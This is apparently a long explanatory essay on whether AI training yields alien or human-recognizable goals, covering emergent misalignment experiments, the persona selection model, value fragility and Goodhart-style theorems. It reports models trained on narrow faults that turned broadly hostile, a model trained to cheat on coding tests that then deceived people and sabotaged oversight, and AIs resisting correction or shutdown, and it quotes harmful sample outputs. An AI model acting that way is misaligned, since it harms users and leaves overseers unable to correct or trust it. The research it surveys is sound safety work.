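Simplicity favours the intended goal only if that goal is simpler for the network to represent than any other goal that would earn as much reward in training. The optimists think it is, because the model has already learned the necessary concepts, while the pessimists expect some other goal to be simpler. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model's understanding of what its developers want doesn't settle this, because gradient descent, not the model, selects the model's goals.

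Whether a preference for simplicity would lead to alien goals depends partly on which goals would earn the reward. If the AI can't plan around its training, a desire for hydrogen won't make it helpful, and training will remove it. The remaining possibilities would mostly be goals that correlate with reward, such as getting approval or reaching the right-hand end of a video game level. Those goals may be unintended, but people can usually understand them and often guess them in advance. An AI that understands its training well enough to scheme could earn the reward whatever it wanted. Its possible goals would then include anything it has a concept for, and even a small difference in simplicity might decide which one it ends up with.

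Researchers could test part of this with the method they used on bad medical advice, by training the same model toward different goals and comparing how stable and efficient the results are. So far they have compared narrow and general versions of harmful behaviour. They could also compare "do what people mean" with a goal such as winning approval, two goals that would lead to nearly the same answers in training.

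## The case that learning from human text gives recognizable goals

Language models learn to imitate people during pretraining, so human motives may be among the simplest for later training to give them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who credit many earlier writers with the main points, developed this idea into the persona selection model. They think an assistant behaves largely like a character the network learned from human writing. They therefore expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, not from drives nobody could have imagined.

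### How post-training could select a character

A pretrained model can simulate many characters. When it processes a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, it has to infer whether the assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training provides evidence in the form of messages paired with replies. Each pair shifts the model toward characters who would have given that reply and away from those who wouldn't. A range of characters always remains possible, and the conversation can narrow it further.

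As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 5% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each insecure program in the training data multiplies the odds of malice by ten. The odds start at 1 to 99, are about even after two programs, and reach about 100 to 1 after four. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the model would have learned nothing about which of them it was simulating.

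Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters in this way because that is easier than building a new source of motives, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. Post-training also consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might, so an existing character will usually fit. The theory allows a model to learn new skills in post-training, such as the format for using a software tool, and it doesn't require the assistant to be the same character in every conversation.

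### Assistants that talk as if they were human

Language models sometimes talk or act as if they were human. Developers had no obvious reason to train for this, but it makes sense if the models are drawing on human characters. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does.

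This is only weak evidence about goals, because a system that learned language from people would probably sound like a person whatever it wanted.

Assistants also make mistakes that no person would. Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then took that back. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author who isn't skilled enough to write a character well. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C may write a character who thinks so too. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and inhuman behaviour can be attributed to lack of skill. A better test is whether the theory can explain how training in one area changes a model's behaviour in another.

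### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case by accident when they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and the effect of bad medical advice described earlier is another example.

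The model did not behave this way all the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight because they showed interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Both figures are far below what the invented calculation would predict, since 6,000 insecure programs should have made it all but certain that the assistant was malicious. Training may shift a model toward a character, but it doesn't match perfect inference from the evidence.

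Betley's team also trained two control models, and neither became broadly hostile. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The second result matters more because only the apparent reason for writing the insecure code had changed.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control could also produce some misalignment. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as class material and added a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. In their illustration, the model answers a question about gender roles sensibly without the classroom wording, but writes that women belong in the kitchen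 when that wording is added. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If these models have learned a villainous character, it appears only when the prompt has something in common with the harmful training examples.

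Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives the clearest case of a model inferring a character. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers all used an unusual format. When a prompt asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler about 31% of the time, and it also became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also mention a less harmful example, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, the model seems to have inferred what kind of person would give the answers it was trained on.

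### How far the effect extends

Researchers at OpenAI found that training a model on bad advice causes even more misalignment beyond the training topic than training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including law, personal finance and mathematics, and found this wider misalignment in every case. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

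They got similar results from reinforcement learning. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training can easily produce general malice, perhaps because the model already represents it. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some models' private reasoning. The change was easy to undo. Training on just 120 examples of secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

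Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of training on insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible, which is worrying if the trend continues. They asked one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

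The timing of the change is some evidence against the persona account. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding task. If the model wrote insecure code because it had taken on the role of a villain, we would expect the insecure code and the villainous behavior to appear together.

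Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the training installs a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. The trained model's answers tended to be more evil on closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Training examples written as requests for advice also had a much stronger effect than examples with the same content written as code.

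These results are strong evidence against a complete change of character. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models draw on human ideas of villainy, because the answers close to the training data were still evil in an ordinary, recognizable way.

### Where the villain comes from

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misalignment inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features that researchers can try to interpret. The feature with the most control over the misalignment was most active on web text in which morally dubious characters speak. When the researchers strengthened it in the normal model, the answers sounded like a comically evil character's. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the misalignment faded. Several of the other important features related to sarcasm and joke advice.

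*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended this work to four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Models seem to learn such characters very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. The paper reports that internal directions for evil and other traits, such as flattery, formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still made it show the traits. Marks and colleagues report that pretrained models also already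 have the internal direction that distinguishes the helpful assistant from other characters. In those models, it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Nadaf tested whether such structures cause emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf identified a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them from the model's activity throughout training on bad examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the examples, so it may have blocked learning more generally. The directions also came from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show at which stage of training they first formed.

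Marks and colleagues caution that all such evidence may be biased toward familiar features, because the features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than those it develops later.

### Why a stock villain is both bad and good news

Emergent misalignment is bad for anyone who relies on these models, because researchers trained in one small fault and got hostility in areas they hadn't touched. A capable system that acted out the plans of a film villain could kill as many people as one that wanted tiny squiggles. Real training can also contain similar faults, such as when a model earns a high score by cheating. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It did not become broadly hostile, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

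The same result is evidence against unrecognizable goals. The training examples established only that the assistant writes insecure code. If most goals consistent with those examples were inhuman and training picked among them haphazardly, the models should have ended up with preferences that mean nothing to us, and different ones each time. Instead they wrote about power, cruelty and easy money, which are familiar motives from thrillers. Nobody intended the models to have these ambitions, but people can recognize them, and researchers have traced some of them to particular kinds of text. Marks and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about safety checks, because auditors who know what deception and resentment look like in human writing can search for them inside a model.

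The way the researchers measured misalignment limits what this evidence can show. They used other models to score answers for harmfulness, and usually excluded incoherent answers. A harmless fascination with something bizarre would have counted as good behaviour, and a baffling answer might have been excluded. Most of the answers were short replies to single questions. A model that writes that it wants to rule the world may only be writing what a fictional villain would say, and these tests don't show whether it would keep working toward that goal for weeks.

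### The actor and the part

A network that can imitate every kind of human need not be like any of them, just as an actress who plays a drunk convincingly is not drunk. No human has ever been able to imitate such a wide range of people. Zack Davis examines this comparison in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia.

Doomimir argues that to predict a conversation in a bar, you need to know what the drunk people know as well as what you already know, and being drunk yourself would only make this harder. Similarly, a network could predict what a kind person would say without being kind.

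Simplicia replies with the example of clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers looked inside networks that had learned to predict the answers to such sums, and found that the networks were really doing the sums, by arranging the numbers around a circle. Doomimir answers that arithmetic is a special case, because there is nothing more to it than knowing how to do it. Simplicia then points out that safety requires only kind behaviour, just as it makes no difference whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character.

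Doomimir compares a well-behaved AI to a con man who pays back five dollars so that you will lend him more. Simplicia objects that this assumes a schemer is already inside the network, using its knowledge of kind people as a tool. In her view, a language model is nothing more than that knowledge. Doomimir accepts this for current models, but expects more powerful ones to search for plans that achieve goals. He argues that because human raters make mistakes, training would favour a planner that works out what the raters will approve of.

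Simplicia objects that networks can learn well despite mistakes in their training data. They can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty wrong labels for every right one, but only if the right label is still more common than any particular wrong one. Raters with a shared blind spot will keep making the same mistake, which makes the wrong answer the most common.

Comparing a language model to an actress shows that human-sounding behaviour doesn't prove human motives, but it gives much less reason to think that the model has other motives behind the part it plays. An actress has ambitions of her own because she had a life before she took the role. A language model had no such life before its training, and pretraining rewards only accurate prediction. If a separate planner with its own goals exists, later training would probably have had to create it.

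### Whether there is anyone behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far an assistant's character explains its behaviour. On one extreme view, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the assistant as a mask for its own inscrutable reasons and might one day take it off. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character as a program and has no goals of its own.

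They also describe a possibility in between. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that tries different characters until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. The developers wouldn't have intended this goal, but anyone who knew how they had trained the system could guess it.

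The available evidence doesn't show which of these views is right. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a purely pretrained model might. It didn't write a poem or reveal a hidden purpose.

Another experiment shows that the assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes as the user. The researchers wrote a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would solve a problem about dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Perhaps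 the network itself had acquired the preference, or perhaps the assistant's traits had carried over into the user's part. Either way, people can easily recognize a preference against helping to poison a city.

A model's preferences may also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing a different character in the prompt could shift the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B.

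### Whether human data helps enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes human-like goals more likely, but think it makes too little difference to matter. In an answer about human data on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters trying to produce the works of Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors improves the monkeys' chances astronomically, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence might keep some drives loosely related to human concepts. But they think caring about people in exactly the right way is a very small target, and that today's chatbots already miss it when they encourage users who are losing touch with reality.

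The monkeys fail because they hit each key independently, and the earlier example of 100 open questions also assumed independence. If post-training selects whole characters, it might select many human values together. This doesn't show that the values would be right in every detail. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI would care about people in the right way, and an AI could fail that test with goals that any human would recognize. Their reply therefore supports a prediction of disaster better than it supports a prediction of alien goals.

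### A character that nobody has written

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but predicts that it will fail because no text records how a real superintelligence behaves, only how fictional ones do. A robot with a friendly character would avoid kicking a baby that is between it and the coffee machine, because many texts show how kind people act around babies. A superintelligence would face choices involving things humans have no concepts for, and it would have to extrapolate what a kind character would do.

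The essay predicts that the guess will go wrong because developers would not shape the character's growth the way people would choose to shape their own. People adjust their values as they learn and reflect, whereas an AI on its way to superintelligence would go through an enormous amount of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The essay argues that this training would change the AI's values in ways we wouldn't endorse, even if they started as a good copy of human values.

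One commenter replied that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow either. If we made ourselves far more intelligent, we would also have to extend our values to unfamiliar situations, and some ways of doing so might be as risky as training an AI. The essay compares AI training with an ideal form of human growth that nobody knows how to achieve.

Another commenter doubted that a model's values would suddenly change when it became superintelligent, and expected it to keep the motives that training had strengthened. This commenter worried more that the model would learn a recognizable motive, resentment, from human writing, which is full of slaves who revolt and workers who hate dull jobs. It might learn a character that hides its resentment until it is strong enough to cause a disaster.

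Developers can also add to the training data. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably, especially to teach traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in the pretraining data made the assistant behave better, while including more descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse. Such stories could describe how a superintelligence ought to act, but human authors would still have to imagine the situations it would face.

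### Systems that don't learn from human text

Steven Byrnes, who defended counting arguments against AI Optimists, expects that the truly dangerous systems will not be language models. He thinks they will learn more the way animals do, by acting and receiving rewards, and will not get their motives from imitating human writing. If he is right, the argument from human data could be true of today's assistants but not apply to the dangerous systems.

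Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require human examples. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without studying any human games. Their skill at pursuing a goal can't have come from a human character. But those systems were trained with a simple, explicit reward for winning, and the goal they pursued was no stranger than that.

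So far, the most capable general-purpose systems have been language models, which counts somewhat against Byrnes's forecast. But developers are giving these models more and more reinforcement learning, so his concern could apply to them too. Marks and colleagues accept that enough reinforcement learning might create new motives that don't come from any character. They did not notice their theory becoming less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausible that the theory will become much less useful in the future.

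## The view that nearly human values become alien when pursued to the limit

Some researchers think an AI that learned almost all of our values from human text could still create a world that nobody would want. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the source of the earlier example of a single pleasant moment repeated forever. The mind in that example cares about nearly everything people care about, but doesn't mind repetition.

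The essay gives two more examples. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the second is possible. He thinks that leaving out any one of several values would ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

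Some people reply that a strange future might be good in its own way. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and aims he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for such variety is itself a human value, and that a mind without it would have no reason to create variety. He also rejects the argument that boredom is so useful that every intelligent mind would feel it. Someone who moved to a new city and wanted only the best possible dinners would try restaurants for a while, then go to the best one every night.

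Researchers use the term "value fragility" for the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a nearly worthless world. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more narrowly that sharing most of our values isn't enough, using the example of an AI that lacks only a love of novelty. They don't expect such an AI because, they write, engineers skilled enough to give it every other value could almost surely stop it from acting before they had finished.

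### Why similar goals can disagree about the best option

The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral views to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the red and green lines stop at the same stations, so it doesn't matter which you take. Past West Oakland, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives a similar example. A Christian and a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace people with systems that produce pleasure more efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a terrible loss.

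Carlsmith discusses a general argument for value fragility in his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. The argument extends Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two goals may rank familiar options similarly, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range, where the two rankings may be unrelated. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal would then score no better on the right goal than an option picked at random. If the options are all the ways to arrange the matter in a galaxy, a random one would almost certainly contain no life.

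Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the two rankings diverge. Mathematical results provide part of that explanation.

### Choosing the best of a million options

Suppose an AI picks the option with the highest score, and each score is the option's true value plus an error. True values follow a bell curve around 0, with about two thirds of them between −1 and 1. In the thin-tailed case, the errors follow the same bell curve and are independent of the true values.

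In the heavy-tailed case, extreme errors are much more common. Most errors are as before, but one option in 1,000 has a fault that inflates its score by at least 100 points. Half of these faults exceed 200 points, a quarter exceed 400, and so on without limit. The table gives the average true value of the option the AI picks.

| Number of options | Thin-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
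| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | Less than 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | Less than 0.01 |

With thin tails, about half of a high score comes from true value, so a wider search keeps finding better options, though more and more slowly. A wider search also helps at first with heavy tails, but only until it is likely to include a faulty option. After that, the AI nearly always picks the option with the largest fault. That option is no better than average, but in a search of a million options it will usually score above 100,000.

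The gain disappears permanently because a few faults add far more points than the others. If every fault added exactly 100 points, a wide enough search would include many equally inflated options, and the AI would pick a good one from among them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for an AI that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If true value has no upper limit, and the errors in the score are independent of it and have thin enough tails, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much thinner ones, the average falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

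They also studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A model could behave as before 99.99% of the time and give an answer that scores a million points in the remaining 0.01%, which would raise its average reward by about 100 points. If such answers weren't too rare to begin with, the penalty would be small, and users would be no better off.

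Kwa and colleagues examined whether real rewards behave like this in two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. In one test, the scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly like a bell curve, and a deliberate search for text with extreme scores found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors had thin tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible text.

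Thin-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. Suppose a score is exactly right for very good and very bad options but unreliable for middling ones. The highest scores will then go to middling options with large errors, even though the errors have thin tails and average zero. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score makes answers worse, and Kwa's team suspects this kind of dependence is the reason.

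Falling back to the average is also much worse in some settings than in others. A chatbot's average option is an ordinary answer from the original model, so the developers would only have wasted their effort, whereas the average option for an AI rearranging a galaxy is dead matter. The theorems therefore support Yudkowsky's conclusion only for a system whose average option is similarly bad and which chooses by a score with large enough errors.

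### Goals that leave something out

Yudkowsky's example involves a missing value, not random errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an AI's goal covers only some of the things people care about. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system want ad revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only the first two, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

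With invented starting values, the system might move through these states:

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves things, because the designers had neglected revenue and engagement. Anyone who checked on it partway would be pleased. But it then keeps going, giving up variety and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in what it measures.

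Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as some of it remains, the AI can give up a little to get more of what the goal includes.

In the example, true value falls from 20 to 14.1, which is bad but not catastrophic. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For any level of true value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a bounded set, so nothing people care about can go to an extreme without eventually pulling true value down. If the thing left out of the goal can also fall far enough, optimizing for the incomplete goal will push true value below any level you choose. The condition fails, and people lose nothing, if they would always accept one more unit of revenue for one less of well-being and the AI can always trade at that rate.

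The theorems also assume that the AI keeps the same goal forever, pursues it as far as possible, and gives the missing things no weight. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if the recommendation system gave variety and well-being even half their proper weight, it would settle at a true value of about 19, close to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the outcome can be good if people update the goal as the AI works. An AI that prevented these updates would remove that protection.

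A goal can also go wrong by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal or go on to its final goal. After reaching the final goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the final goal is worth 1,000 points and the agent can reach it about once every 1,000 steps, for an average of one point per step. If training mistakenly makes the instrumental goal worth 50 points, the agent can collect 50 points at every step by staying there, so it will never go on to the final goal. It is like someone who saves for a holiday, comes to enjoy having savings and never goes. The small error has a large effect because the agent can collect the wrong reward repeatedly.

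### What reflection could change

Value fragility concerns what a system does once it has settled on its values. Reflection could change the values themselves. It might lead minds that start out different to the same values, or cause the values of initially similar minds to diverge.

One reason to expect values to drift is that a mind can often repair inconsistent preferences in several ways. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can become consistent by reversing any one of these, and each choice puts a different drink first. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's view that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct values in this way. An AI whose goal fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere gets no such feedback. Once it is powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it, reflection could lead its values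 almost anywhere.

Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to people, who also have many conflicting drives. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experience forever, or with life in a machine that simulated wonderful experiences. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of a future that has lost its value. If these friends still held their views after careful reflection, their ideal futures would be about as worthless to Yudkowsky as a universe of paperclips.

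Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They have much in common, including many habits of thought, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. A person's values can also shift a little after reading a book or falling in love, so if every small difference in values were disastrous, you couldn't trust even your future self with unlimited power.

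Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would create something far better than paperclips. But anyone who uses value fragility and unpredictable reflection to argue that AIs can't be trusted with the future needs to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to most humans. One possible explanation is that people would largely agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

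In another essay, he questions the idea that we should value whatever we would value if we knew everything. A version of him with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this version showing him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors to compute something he has no concept for. It compares the computation to happiness, but says the computation probably isn't conscious. It also tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether his later self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

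He makes a similar point with the example of a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist will probably regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but will think afterwards that it revealed something important. If there are no moral facts to check against, we have to decide which kinds of change count as learning, and our present values will influence that decision.

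An AI could begin with human values and end up with alien ones even if nothing went wrong in its training, and the same could happen to us. A future that looks alien now might be one we would come to endorse, so its strangeness doesn't prove it is bad. But if our values changed gradually, we could object along the way, whereas an AI that reflected quickly and alone might present us with the result when it was too late to refuse.

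### Whether caring a little would be enough

Value fragility is about how good the future would be, not whether anyone would survive. An AI might waste nearly the whole universe by human standards and still leave people alone. Christiano and others argue that even a faint concern for people could save them, because sparing them would take so few of the AI's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and our galaxy contains more than 100 billion other stars.

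How weakly an AI can care about humans and still spare them depends on what else it wants. Suppose it has a billion units of resources, gets one point for each unit it turns into squiggles, and has to give up one unit to keep humanity alive. It will spare us if it values our survival at five points, but at half a point it will use that last unit for squiggles too, however many it has already made. Christiano's argument therefore works best for an AI whose other desires are nearly satisfied, so that it has little use for the extra resources. The AI might also lose more by sparing people than the resources they use, for example if they might build a rival.

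Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training text mentions. Even if it did, and one of its billions of preferences was for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them.

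They also think the AI could interpret the phrase in many ways that we would hate, and they offer the following examples as illustrations rather than predictions. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or satisfy their spite as readily as their love. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

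The list shows many ways to care a little, but not how likely each is. The outcomes also vary enormously. Living under the moral standards of the 2020s would be stifling, but most people would choose it over death. An AI that had learned the word "people" from human writing would know that it doesn't include nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI can know what people mean without wanting it. But if the AI did acquire this preference from human text, the ordinary meaning seems more likely than a bizarre one.

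The two sides also mean different things by a good outcome. Christiano's argument is about survival. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people there were happy.

### Whether small differences have to matter

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) objects that the examples in *Value is Fragile* each remove a value completely, so they don't show what happens when every value is present but slightly off. She compares the argument to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But networks trained on photographs generate faces that nearly always have noses. Grace suspects that the argument seemed stronger in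 2009 because people expected programmers to write down an AI's values by hand.

Grace also points out that people's values differ, probably even after reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, the future it created might be no worse for you than one chosen by another person. She asks what kind of small difference would be disastrous, and doubts that caring slightly too much about satisfaction compared with joy would ruin the universe.

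A published reply to Grace distinguishes between two kinds of small difference between an AI's values and ours. In the harmless kind, the AI's judgment is close to ours for every possible option. If it never misjudges an option's value by more than one point, its choice can be at most two points worse than the best option, because at worst it overrates its choice by one point and underrates the best option by one. This holds however many options it searches.

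In the dangerous kind of difference, the AI's judgment is nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few unusual ones. For example, people might train an AI to keep them safe by rewarding it whenever their cameras show that all is well. The AI's goal would match theirs in almost every case, but the AI would rate tampering with the cameras highest. A difference in taste between two people is usually the harmless kind, since neither would want someone to fool their cameras.

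The reply also argues that Grace's faces are the wrong comparison. A network that generates faces imitates typical examples, whereas an AI with extreme power would look for the best option. If you search for the image that a face detector scores highest, you get something that isn't a face. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that imitates how people act than for one that searches for whatever maximizes a learned score, which is where the case for fragility is strongest.

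Grace also responds that if maximizing a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, it should cause smaller problems long before then, giving companies a commercial reason to build systems that maximize less. No physical system can be a perfect maximizer anyway. How far an AI falls short of that, and whether the shortfall makes it safe, is a separate question from how close its values are to ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, and they don't think developers would have to specify every human value perfectly. But they doubt that current training methods could reliably produce that goal. So they and Grace disagree mostly about how accurately training can convey what people want, and less about whether a slightly imperfect goal could ever be good enough.

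The differences between people's values can also support the opposite of Grace's conclusion. She is the main author of the AI Impacts page about the utilitarian and the Christian, which presents an argument that powerful AI is dangerous even if it does exactly what its users want, because the users' ideal futures might horrify everyone else. AI Impacts adds that people might agree with one another after enough reflection.

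Carlsmith notes that people have never had to find out what a neighbour would do with the whole universe. They live together partly because they share some values, but also because laws, incentives and other people's power limit what anyone can do. He thinks much of the danger in these scenarios comes from giving any single agent total control. A reader of his essay added that if powerful agents with different values always made our lives worse, population growth would too, and it doesn't seem to.

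But having many AIs instead of one wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks might be peaceful and still have no place for people. Carlsmith concludes that protecting good values requires some power, but not total control of the future.

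## The view that strange motives can still produce safe behaviour

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values might create a nearly worthless world if it had enough power and pursued those values to the limit. But he doesn't think strange motives have to lead to disaster. He argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world, not one they would trust with the whole future. He made this case in his November 2025 essay, shortly before he joined Anthropic, and again a month later in a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*.

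### The argument he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares

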